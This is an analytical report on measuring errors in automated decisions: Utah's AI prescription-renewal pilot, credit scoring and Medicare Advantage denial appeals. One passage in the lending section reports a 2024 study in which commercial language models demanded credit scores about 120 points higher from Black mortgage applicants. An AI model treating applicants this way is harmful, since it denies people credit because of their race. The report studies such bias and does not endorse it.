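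The state also reported a figure of 97%. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and the state counted the renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it. The second doctor agreed with the AI in about two thirds of these cases, leaving about 22 renewals per 1,000 requests that neither doctor approved. By this measure, the AI's sensitivity rises to 90%.

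Second opinions are a sensible way to settle disputes, but here they could only raise the agreement rate, because no second doctor reviewed the 655 renewals that the first had approved. If second doctors had objected to 5% of those, both doctors would have approved only 86% of the AI's renewals. According to Fierce Healthcare, the reviewers were also physicians working for Doctronic, the company under test.

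### What agreement misses

The reviewers judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered, so both lacked any fact that the patient left out and Surescripts did not hold. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the AI office lists information that a full health record may contain but a pharmacy record does not reliably show, including kidney function, blood pressure trends, allergic reactions and hospital discharge notes. One example is a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone who takes a common type of antidepressant. If that patient does not mention the diagnosis, the AI may recommend a renewal, and a doctor who reads the same interview may approve it. The pilot would then count a possible error as an agreement.

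Doctors may also agree because the AI has already given an answer. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, warned Utah's medical board of this "automation bias". The Dane County judge disagreed with the risk score less often after seeing it. Utah's reviewers questioned 9% of the recommended renewals, but they might have objected to more if they had not seen the AI's recommendation first. The company could test this by having doctors decide a random set of requests before they see the recommendation.

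Agreement is measured on the day of the decision, so it also leaves out what happens to the patient afterwards. About three months into the pilot, the AI office wrote on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. But a doctor had to authorise every prescription in that period, so the record reflects the work of the AI and the doctors together and shows little about the AI alone.

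Utah defends the agreement rate mainly by saying that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, a claim it makes in *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the medical board. This is a fair point, because if doctors differ over one renewal in ten, no system can match all of them, and 91% may be as high as another doctor would score. However, equal rates can hide different kinds of disagreement. Doctors might differ with one another mostly over whether to order a routine blood test, and with the AI over missed signs of bleeding. High agreement is also easy to reach when most requests are routine. Two doctors who each approved 91% of requests at random would agree 84% of the time.

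Grading the disagreements by risk addresses part of this problem. Doctronic scored each one on a published scale of medical risk, and according to the AI office, the reported cases ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". This is better than a plain count, which gives a dispute over an antihistamine the same weight as one over a blood thinner. But Doctronic did the grading itself, and it graded only disagreements, so a dangerous renewal that the doctor also approved would receive no grade.

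The published agreement rate averages over all the drugs on the list, so it could not have revealed that at least one of them was a problem. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly questioned several drugs, and the AI office then proposed to remove flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. It also proposed that patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor at about day 90. According to the state's slides, one drug has since come off the list. Clinicians found these risks by considering each drug separately.

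### How much 250 patients can show

Suppose reviewers find no serious error in 250 cases. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^250. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%, so at the usual 95% confidence level, the data are consistent with a rate of up to about 1.2%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on an event's rate at about 3 ÷ n after n cases without one. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

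| Cases with no serious error | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 180 | 1.7% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The first row matters because the AI recommends renewal in only 72% of cases, so 250 requests yield about 180 renewals that could be dangerous approvals. Even at a serious error rate of 1.2%, 100,000 renewals a year could include 1,200 serious errors. The true rate may be far lower, but phase one is too small to show it. Phase two would tighten the upper limit on the rate considerably, which is a good reason to review every case in it rather than a tenth.

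The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error and that later patients resemble the early ones. The AI office acknowledges that people who choose to use the service may differ from other patients in unknown ways. The 250 patients are also spread over 190 drugs, so there are very few for each drug. If five of them take apixaban and all five renewals are sound, the upper limit on the error rate for that drug is still 45%.

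Doctors who review only a sample of renewals in phase three would detect rare errors slowly. If the AI issued 1,000 renewals a month and made one serious error each month, doctors who reviewed 5–10% of the renewals would find one every 10 to 20 months on average.

### Wrong renewals and wrong escalations

A needless escalation can usually be corrected, because the request goes to a doctor, who can see that the AI was too cautious and renew the prescription. The patient loses time, which can matter if the tablets have already run out.

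A wrong renewal gives no one an obvious reason to review it, because the patient received the drug they asked for. The patient may then take it for up to 90 days while a kidney problem gets worse or the risk of bleeding grows. A pharmacist may notice the error, or the patient may develop symptoms and call a doctor, but stopping the drug at that point cannot reverse a haemorrhage that has already happened.

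The number of these errors that doctors can correct changes from phase to phase, even if the AI's error rate stays the same. This would apply to the 22 renewals per 1,000 requests that neither doctor approved, even if reviewers could spot the same cases in every phase.

| | Stopped before issue | Found after issue | Not found by review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Phase 2 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
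| Phase 3 | 0 | 1–2 | 20–21 |

The same agreement rate can therefore occur with very different amounts of harm after doctors correct the errors. In phase two, the amount of harm depends on how soon a doctor reviews the prescription. State officials wrote that a doctor would do so soon after the AI issues it, but Schedule B sets no deadline.

The difference also matters for setting the AI's threshold. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. If tuning removed 40 of the 87 needless escalations per 1,000 requests but added four wrong renewals, agreement with the first doctor would rise from 85% to 88%. The change would reduce harm only if a needless escalation is more than a tenth as bad as a wrong renewal (4 ÷ 40). That condition could hold in phase one, when a doctor stops the wrong renewals, but fail in phase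 three, when most of them reach the patient. The state has so far been careful, and its data sheet, as quoted by TechTarget, calls overcaution in a new system "appropriate and welcome".

### The doctors' objections and the state's comparison

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The eleven members who signed the letter complain that the board learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argue that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Michelle Mello of Stanford similarly points out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check on other health problems. Reviewing renewals one at a time would not detect this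 loss, because each renewal could be correct while the patient went years without a visit. The agreement limits how many refills a patient can have before seeing a clinician, but Schedule B does not give the number.

The state refused the next day, saying a doctor was reviewing every decision. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that backed suspension, replied in effect that doctors can end up approving the AI's decisions without really checking them, and asked for records of when doctors override it. The state's answer also covers only phase one, and the American College of Physicians objected to what comes later. It wrote that agreement with reviewers does not by itself show that the tool is safe to use independently, and urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence exists. It wants studies to count missed problems, wrongly denied refills and worse results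 for underserved groups.

The state's better argument, made by its AI office, is that ordinary renewals often get little attention. A covering clinician may work through a queue of requests with limited review of each patient, and telehealth doctors renew drugs for people whose records they have never seen. A Utah pharmacist can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. Requiring the AI to have a patient's full health record would hold it to a standard that several of these existing routes do not meet.

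The same memorandum contains much of the reply. The office accepts that a pharmacist may know the patient and that past records matter most in long-term illness. It argues that the list already leaves out the riskiest cases by excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it proposes to require laboratory results for two drugs on the list, apixaban and the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone. It also concedes that precise national data on how closely clinicians review renewals are limited.

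Nobody knows the error rate of the process that the AI would replace. The state could estimate it by mixing a random sample of ordinary Utah renewals with the AI's and having the same reviewers judge them all without knowing the source. The AI's 9% would look good if the reviewers wanted more information in 20% of the ordinary renewals, but bad if they wanted it in only 3%.

For some patients, the realistic alternative is no renewal. The office cites estimates that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and that about 125,000 Americans die each year because people do not take their medicines as prescribed. Easier renewals would not prevent all of those deaths, since they do not help people who forget their tablets or cannot afford them. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. If the pilot reduces that difficulty,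 the benefit could outweigh the harm from a fair number of wrong renewals, but in the spring the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

The office settled on a compromise in May. Doctronic would encourage patients to share their full records or take a free telehealth appointment, and would record why any patients declined. The office also wanted the company to delete a clause in its terms of service that disclaimed liability for malpractice, and to stop applying a cap on damages that could be as low as $200. Those two changes would make it easier for an injured patient to get a remedy, though they would not prevent errors.

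### The pilot since the summer

The dispute continued into July, when *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the board wanted the pilot halted. Fierce Healthcare reported that by about August, seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. Either fewer than 250 patients had used it or the state was keeping it in that phase. By then, the AI office had formed a working group with the board and begun an independent review of the results. Mello had found in March that the plans included no such review.

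Utah has since extended the approach. In *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, Stevens (2026) reported in October on pilots ranging from prescription renewals to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*. The state's agreement with another company, Legion Health, also starts with close supervision of the first 250 requests, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's original 12 months ended on 24 October 2026, so any later prescription renewals depend on an extension, which the agreement allows once, for up to a year.

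## Good borrowers refused by credit scores

A credit score estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan. Credit bureaus calculate scores from records of past borrowing, and lenders either show them to staff or use them to decide applications automatically. In this section, a false positive is a refused applicant who would have repaid, and a false negative is a loan to someone who defaults. A lender's accounts show defaults but not which refused applicants would have repaid, so all its usual statistics can improve while it turns away more good borrowers.

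### What lenders measure

The most familiar statistic is the default rate among approved loans. Lenders usually count a loan as in default once the borrower is 90 days behind. To compare scores, they use the AUC or the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1, so a useless score has a Gini of 0 and a perfect one has a Gini of 1. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap, across all possible cutoffs, between the share of defaulters who score below the cutoff and the share of good borrowers who do. The approval rate at a fixed loss is the share of applicants a lender could accept without exceeding a chosen default rate.

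Suppose a lender's staff approve 800 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 760 repay and 40 default. The lender tests an old credit score and a new one on these 800 loans. Each score sorts borrowers into a high band and a low band.

| | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| High band | 390 repaid, 10 defaulted | 590 repaid, 10 defaulted |
| Low band | 370 repaid, 30 defaulted | 170 repaid, 30 defaulted |
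| AUC | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Gini | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| KS | 26 points | 53 points |
| Loans it could approve with at most 2.5% defaulting | 400 | 600 |

The new score is better on every line. (Gini and KS match here only because there are two bands.) The lender then replaces its staff with the new score and approves only the high band. Suppose that 140 of the 200 people the staff refused would have repaid, and that the new score puts all 200 in the low band. For the next 1,000 similar applicants, the results are:

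| | Staff | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 800 | 600 |
| Defaults | 40 | 10 |
| Default rate among approved loans | 5% | 1.7% |
| Good borrowers refused | 140 | 310 |

The lender now refuses 34% of good borrowers, up from 16%. Its test included 170 good borrowers in the low band only because the staff had lent to them. Once the score replaces the staff's judgment, people like them get no loans, so the lender has no evidence that they would have repaid.

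The approval rate at a fixed loss is misleading here because it compares the new score with the old one, although the staff approved more people than were approved under either score. If a lender actually approves more of the same applicants and the default rate does not rise, it must be lending to more good borrowers. It is therefore more useful to compare the number approved under the new score with the number the staff approved.

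The switch prevents 30 defaults but adds 170 wrongful refusals, so it breaks even when a wrongful refusal costs 30 ÷ 170, or about 18%, as much as a default. If a default costs the lender $5,000 and a good loan earns it $500, a wrongful refusal costs the lender 10% as much as a default, and the lender gains from the switch. If each wrongly refused applicant also loses $500, the figure rises to 20% and the switch does more harm than it prevents.

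### Estimating what refused applicants would have done

Lenders try to fill in the missing outcomes with methods called reject inference. In a common version, an analyst builds a model on approved loans, uses it to guess whether refused applicants would have repaid, and retrains it on both groups. This assumes that refused applicants would repay as often as approved ones with the same recorded facts. If staff refused people for good reasons that nobody recorded, such as evasive answers about a job, the guesses will be too optimistic. The retrained model can't reveal the problem, because it was trained on those guesses.

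*AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses from their bank statements, shows how easily using a model to check past rejections can become circular. The researchers built a scorecard on approved applicants and applied it to 264 rejected ones. It rated none of them low risk, which the researchers took as a sign that the rejections were based on genuine credit risk. But nobody knows whether any of the 264 would have repaid. The scorecard's ratings match the earlier decisions, and they would also match if the scorecard had reproduced the original underwriters' mistakes.

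*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) found that even a more careful form of reject inference, which estimates whether refused applicants would have repaid, could improve credit scores only modestly. Correcting the evaluation of the scores to account for refused applicants helped more, and using the corrected estimates to choose how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%.

Researchers can also look at how refused applicants handle other debts. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, followed people whom American lenders had refused a mortgage, and recorded whether they fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. This method uses real behaviour instead of a guess, although someone who manages a credit card may still struggle with a mortgage. It also can't assess people whom every lender refuses, since they have no other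 loans to follow.

The most direct remedy is to approve some applicants at random from those the lender would normally refuse. Suppose a lender would refuse 20,000 people a year but lends to 400 of them, chosen by lottery. If 120 default, it can estimate that 30% of the whole group would default, give or take about 4.5 percentage points, and that its usual policy turns away roughly 14,000 good borrowers a year. At the costs used above, the lender loses $460,000 on the test. Choosing mainly from applicants just below the cutoff would be cheaper, but the lender would learn little about the rest. Some of the 400 would also be left with debts they cannot repay, so a lender might start with small loans.

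Blattner and Nelson found a natural substitute for the lottery. American regulators periodically examine how well banks serve their local communities, and banks approve more mortgages just before an examination. The extra borrowers are people the bank would normally have narrowly refused, so their repayment records show how risky such applicants are.

### Thin files and noisy scores

Blattner and Nelson linked credit records for 50 million Americans to data on their income, likely race and mortgages. They checked how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default among mortgage applicants. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else.

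The main cause they identified was differences in credit records, which explained about half of the gap in accuracy. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have a "thin file", with only one or two accounts on record. The AUC was 0.72 for people with thin files, compared with 0.85 for people with 10 to 14 accounts. Minority applicants were also more likely to have a serious past default, which makes the next one harder to predict. The rest of the gap may partly reflect less stable incomes, which also make future defaults harder to predict.

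Better algorithms did not close the gap. Blattner and Nelson trained their own models, some on 219 facts from the credit report, then built separate models for each group and gave minority applicants more weight in training. None of this made much difference, and adding payday-loan records did not help either.

Noise harms good borrowers because a sensible lender gives less weight to a noisy score and more to the average for similar applicants. Suppose two applicants both have a true creditworthiness of 80 out of 100, and both are scored at 80. The average for similar applicants is 50, and the lender approves anyone it estimates at 65 or above. The first applicant has a long credit record, so the lender gives her score 80% of the weight and estimates her at 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74. The second has a thin file, so his score gets only 40% of the weight and his estimate is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50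 = 62. The lender refuses him even though it has no bias against either applicant.

Blattner and Nelson estimated that if credit scores were as precise for minority and low-income applicants as for others, the disparities in approval rates and in how efficiently lenders choose among applicants would shrink by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders had refused inefficiently. The problem also perpetuates itself, because people who are refused credit build up less credit history.

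In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro calculated how much profit lenders would keep if they approved the same share of good borrowers in every racial group. They used about 300,000 American credit scores and assumed that a lender breaks even if 82% of borrowers repay. This rule, which they called equal opportunity and preferred to the alternatives, kept 92.8% of the highest possible profit, while a single cutoff for everyone kept 99.3%. Equalized odds, which also requires lenders to approve the same share of defaulters in every group, kept 80.2%. Equal opportunity moves the cost of poor predictions from borrowers to lenders, which gives lenders a reason to collect better data. But American law forbids lenders to set different cutoffs by race.

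*Predictably Unequal?*, a 2022 paper by Andreas Fuster and colleagues, compared a traditional statistical model with a more flexible machine learning model on US mortgages. The machine learning model predicted default better overall, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the change. In a simulated market, it also widened the differences in interest rates between and within groups.

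### Loan officers compared with algorithms

Noise in credit scores is not enough reason to keep loan officers, who may make worse use of the same files. *Rise of the Machines*, by Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams, reports an experiment that compared human and automated underwriting on 140,000 randomly assigned applications for American car loans. Loans underwritten by the algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. This is strong evidence that the algorithm served the lender better. But both figures cover only loans that the lender made, so they don't show which method refused more good borrowers.

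Will Dobbie and colleagues came closer to measuring wrongful refusals in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, a 2021 study of a high-cost British lender. Applicants were assigned to strict or lenient loan examiners more or less at random, much as defendants are assigned to New York's bail judges, so the researchers could estimate the profit on applicants who only just got a loan. Among these borrowers, immigrants and older people were more profitable in the long run than others, which means the examiners had held them to a stricter standard.

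The researchers found no such bias when they used the short-run measure by which the lender judged its examiners. A machine learning rule aimed at long-run profit could have raised profits and removed the bias. But a rule trained on the short-run measure might have reproduced it, and examiners rewarded for long-run profit might have reduced it themselves. A lender that changes the decision-maker and the target together can't tell which change produced the improvement.

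Language models can respond to an applicant's race, a risk that conventional scorecards mostly avoid. In 2024 Donald Bowen and colleagues gave several commercial models real mortgage applications in which they varied the stated race and credit score. Black applicants needed scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to get the same approval rate. Telling the models to avoid bias almost eliminated the gap. Newer models may behave differently. The experiment tested only whether the models treated otherwise identical applicants of different races alike, and a model that does so could still refuse too many applicants of every race who would have repaid.

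### When many lenders use the same score

A refused borrower can apply elsewhere, so a wrongful refusal is easier to recover from than a wrongful week in jail. A good borrower needs only one lender to approve the loan, though each application takes time and many recent ones can lower a credit score.

A good borrower refused by one lender can get a loan from another only if the lenders make different mistakes. Suppose 10,000 good borrowers each apply to five lenders, and each lender's staff wrongly refuse 30% of them, independently of the others. Only 0.3^5 of the borrowers, or about 24 people, get no loan. If all five lenders adopt one score that wrongly refuses 10%, they all refuse the same 1,000 people. The score's error rate is a third of the staff's, but it leaves about 40 times as many good borrowers without a loan.

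The actual difference would be smaller because real loan officers are not independent. They read similar credit files and may share prejudices. Still, inconsistency among lenders gives a good borrower another chance. This reverses part of the argument about bail, where inconsistency among judges is plainly a defect because defendants cannot choose another judge.

Researchers call widespread reliance on the same system algorithmic monoculture. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled firms hiring from the same pool of candidates. In the model, each firm benefits by adopting an algorithm that is more accurate than its own staff, but if all of them adopt it, the average quality of their hires can fall. With a shared algorithm, a firm that chooses after its rival gets no independent opinion of the remaining candidates. The result is theoretical and does not show that this has happened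 in credit markets.

In *Picking on the Same Person?* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues measure this problem by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. For the five lenders sharing a score, the result is 0.1 / 0.1^5, or 10,000. In the paper's experiments, systems trained on the same data were more likely to fail the same individuals. Lenders using different models could therefore still make the same mistakes if those models were trained on the same credit records.

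Blattner and Nelson note that landlords, insurers and employers use credit scores too. A wrong score could therefore deprive someone of a flat or a job as well as a loan, and applying to another bank would not fix that.

### Loans that harm the borrower

Approving more people can hurt some of them. Borrowers who default may lose a car or a home, and their credit scores fall, so a false negative (approving someone who later defaults) can harm the applicant as well as the lender.

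In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Lydia Liu and colleagues simulated lending in which repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs a repayment chance of at least 80% to break even.

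| Chance of repayment | Expected change in score | Lender's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | Approve |
| 70% | +7.5 | Refuse |
| 60% | −15 | Refuse |

People with a 70% chance of repaying would gain on average from loans that the lender has reason to refuse, while people with a 60% chance would be worse off on average if approved. Liu and colleagues showed that requiring either equal approval rates or equal opportunity can push lending to a disadvantaged group past the point where it helps, leaving the group with lower credit scores than if the lender had maximised profit. A credit score is a narrow measure of welfare, but the result is a good reason to track what happens to borrowers after approval as well as how many are approved.

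### What American lenders must explain

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell refused applicants why they were refused, in an adverse action notice. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that Congress wanted people to learn, for example, that they had changed jobs too recently. Under Regulation B, which implements the law, lenders cannot simply state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

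The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes the official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. A lender normally has 30 days to notify the applicant once the application is complete. If a score caused the refusal, the lender must give reasons that the score actually used and may not leave out a principal one. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may say "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short or how long would have been enough.

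Lenders may also choose how to pick the reasons they give for a refusal. One method lists the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who barely passed. Another uses the average for all applicants, which can produce a different list for the same person. The applicant can't learn from either list what change would have led to approval.

These notices help most when the data are wrong. An applicant who has never missed a payment but is refused for "delinquent credit obligations" can dispute the entry with the credit bureau. Someone refused for having too little credit history may have no errors to correct, and the notice requirement gives her no right to have a person reconsider the decision.

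In 2023 guidance on how the rules apply to AI, the agency warned that lenders could rely on its sample checklist of reasons only if the items reflected the real grounds for refusal, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023). In May 2025 it withdrew that guidance, an earlier document on complex algorithms, and 65 others. The regulation still requires lenders to give specific, accurate reasons, but they have less official advice on how to do so with a complicated model.

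### The loss of the federal effects test

An applicant cannot tell from an individual notice whether a credit score leads lenders to wrongly refuse one group more often than another. Disparate-impact law addresses such patterns by making a lender liable for a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group, unless the practice has a legitimate business justification.

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB removed this "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the agency had never taken that position in the nearly 50 years since the law was enacted, and most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. The rule took effect on 21 July. Intentional discrimination remains illegal,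 but as the agency now reads the law, a gap in error rates alone no longer creates liability under it.

The legal position is not settled. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the rule in federal court (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such lawsuit. In September, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other fields (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

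New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, describes the industry's argument that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. This objection has force against setting separate cutoffs by race, but it is weaker against seeking more informative data on every applicant with little credit history, which could reduce wrongful refusals without using race.

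### Automated refusals in Europe

European law gives applicants a right to challenge some automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Organisations may make them if a contract requires it, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

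In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered who makes such a decision. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, had given a lender negative information about a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that lenders made the decisions. On that view, the woman could not have got an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and the lender did not know how the score was calculated.

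The Court of Justice rejected this argument, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract, as National Law Review reports. The ruling relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, according to Verfassungsblog (2023). A lender therefore can't take a score outside Article 22 simply by having an employee approve the result. The Court of Justice left it to the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

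A second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), settled what a credit agency has to explain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her little more than that it had given certain personal characteristics equal weight. A court-appointed expert thought she should receive the formula, her value on each factor and a list of other people's scores from the surrounding year, so that she could check the explanation.

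The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation must let a person understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025). The agency need not publish its algorithm. If it claims the details are secret, it must give them to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*.

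These rights go further than an American notice, especially where an applicant can have a person review pay slips or rent payments that the score left out. But applicants still have to ask. To find out how many good borrowers lenders refuse because of a score, a regulator would need evidence from people who never complained, such as the repayment records of a random sample of applicants whom the lender approved despite their scores.

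## What appeal reversals show about insurance denials

Lenders rarely learn that they were wrong to refuse someone, but health insurers get some evidence because patients can appeal. Insurers in the main American public programme must report how many appeals succeed. Critics of automated denials therefore often quote the reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that the insurer overturns, though it is much weaker evidence than it seems.

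Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its members belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for a fixed monthly payment per member, so an insurer that pays for less care keeps more money. Nearly all members of these plans need prior authorization, the insurer's advance approval, for at least some costly care. This section treats a denial as the flagged outcome, so a false positive is a denial of care that meets Medicare's coverage rules, and a false negative is an approval of care that doesn't.

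### The range that appeals leave open

The health policy organisation KFF analysed insurers' own reports for *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). It found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

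Let a be the share of denials that people appeal and r the share of appeals that succeed, and suppose for now that every appeal decision is correct. Then a × r of all denials were certainly wrong. Nobody has checked the remaining 1 − a, so anything from none to all of them could be wrong:

lowest share wrong = a × r = 0.115 × 0.807 = 9.3%

highest share wrong = a × r + (1 − a) = 9.3% + 88.5% = 97.8%.

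Insurers therefore wrongly denied between 380,000 and 4 million requests. As a share of denials, the width of this range is always 1 − a, so the reversal rate doesn't affect it. If insurers had reversed every appealed denial, the range would still have been 88.5 percentage points wide.

The same calculation can be done for particular kinds of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives figures for three kinds of facility that take patients after a hospital stay. The earlier KFF analysis covers the few services for which traditional Medicare, the government-run alternative, required prior authorization in 2022.

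| | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned | Share of denials wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% to 97.8% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17.1% to 99.1% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13.3% to 82.3% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13.0% to 77.0% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% to 95.4% |

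Nursing facilities have by far the highest reversal rate, but that doesn't make them the worst case. For every 1,000 requests for each type of care, insurers reversed about 21 denials of nursing care and 84 denials of long-term hospital care, and another 416 long-term hospital denials were never appealed.

### Why appealed denials are unusual

About four fifths of appealed denials were wrong, but the share for all denials is probably lower because people choose which ones to appeal. A doctor's office has more reason to spend time appealing a case it expects to win, so the appealed cases are probably stronger than the rest. The traditional Medicare figures fit this explanation. People appealed only 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment, and 63.9% of those appeals succeeded. They appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport, and 26.3% of those appeals succeeded. The services differ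 in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Patients also don't appeal for reasons unrelated to the strength of their case. The Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* describes callers to its helpline who don't know how to begin an appeal or can't wait for the result. The sickest patients may be the least able to fight a wrong denial. Long-term nursing home residents, for instance, had 40% of their requests for skilled nursing care denied, compared with 11% for everyone else. If these residents also appeal less, reversals will understate the errors made against them.

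A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was a mistake. KFF notes that the appeal may have supplied a document missing from the original request. If that explained half of the reversals in 2024, the lowest possible share of wrong denials would fall from 9.3% to 4.6%. Insurers may also concede appeals for tactical reasons. If an insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's star rating, a public quality score. An insurer that expects few appeals might find it cheaper to concede them all. The Becker's article *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that UnitedHealth, the parent of one of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, overturned 99.7% of its appealed nursing facility denials.

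Appeal decisions can also be wrong in the other direction, because the insurer that made the denial decides the first appeal and may wrongly uphold its own denial. Unless we assume that appeals are decided correctly, the range is 0% to 100%.

All this makes the reversal rate a poor target for regulators. Some members of Congress have proposed penalties for insurers that reverse too many of their denials on appeal. An insurer could avoid the penalty by making better first decisions, but also by rejecting more appeals.

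### Checking the denials that nobody appealed

The remedy is to take a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed, and have independent doctors review them. If the sample shows that a share u of unappealed denials was wrong, then

share of all denials wrong = a × r + (1 − a) × u.

Suppose reviewers check 400 unappealed denials from 2024 and find that 60, or 15%, were wrong. The total share of wrong denials is then 9.3% + 0.885 × 15%, or about 22.6%. Sampling error adds roughly 3 points either way, so this review would shrink the range from 88.5 points to about six.

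For the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), coding experts and doctors reviewed a random sample of denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in one week of June 2019. The final sample had 247 prior authorization cases, according to a legal summary by Pandya. Of the denied requests, 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. The Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows* puts this at 1,631 wrong denials that week, or nearly 85,000 a year at the same pace.

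In 2019, people appealed 7.5% of denials and insurers overturned more than 80% of those. Based on appeals alone, the share of wrong denials could have been anywhere between about 6% and 99%. The true share was near the low end of that range, so treating the reversal rate as the error rate would have overestimated it about sixfold. But most of the errors also went uncorrected. Advisory Board (2022) reports that insurers reversed only about 3% of their prior authorization denials, so at least 10 of every 100 denials were wrong and stayed in force.

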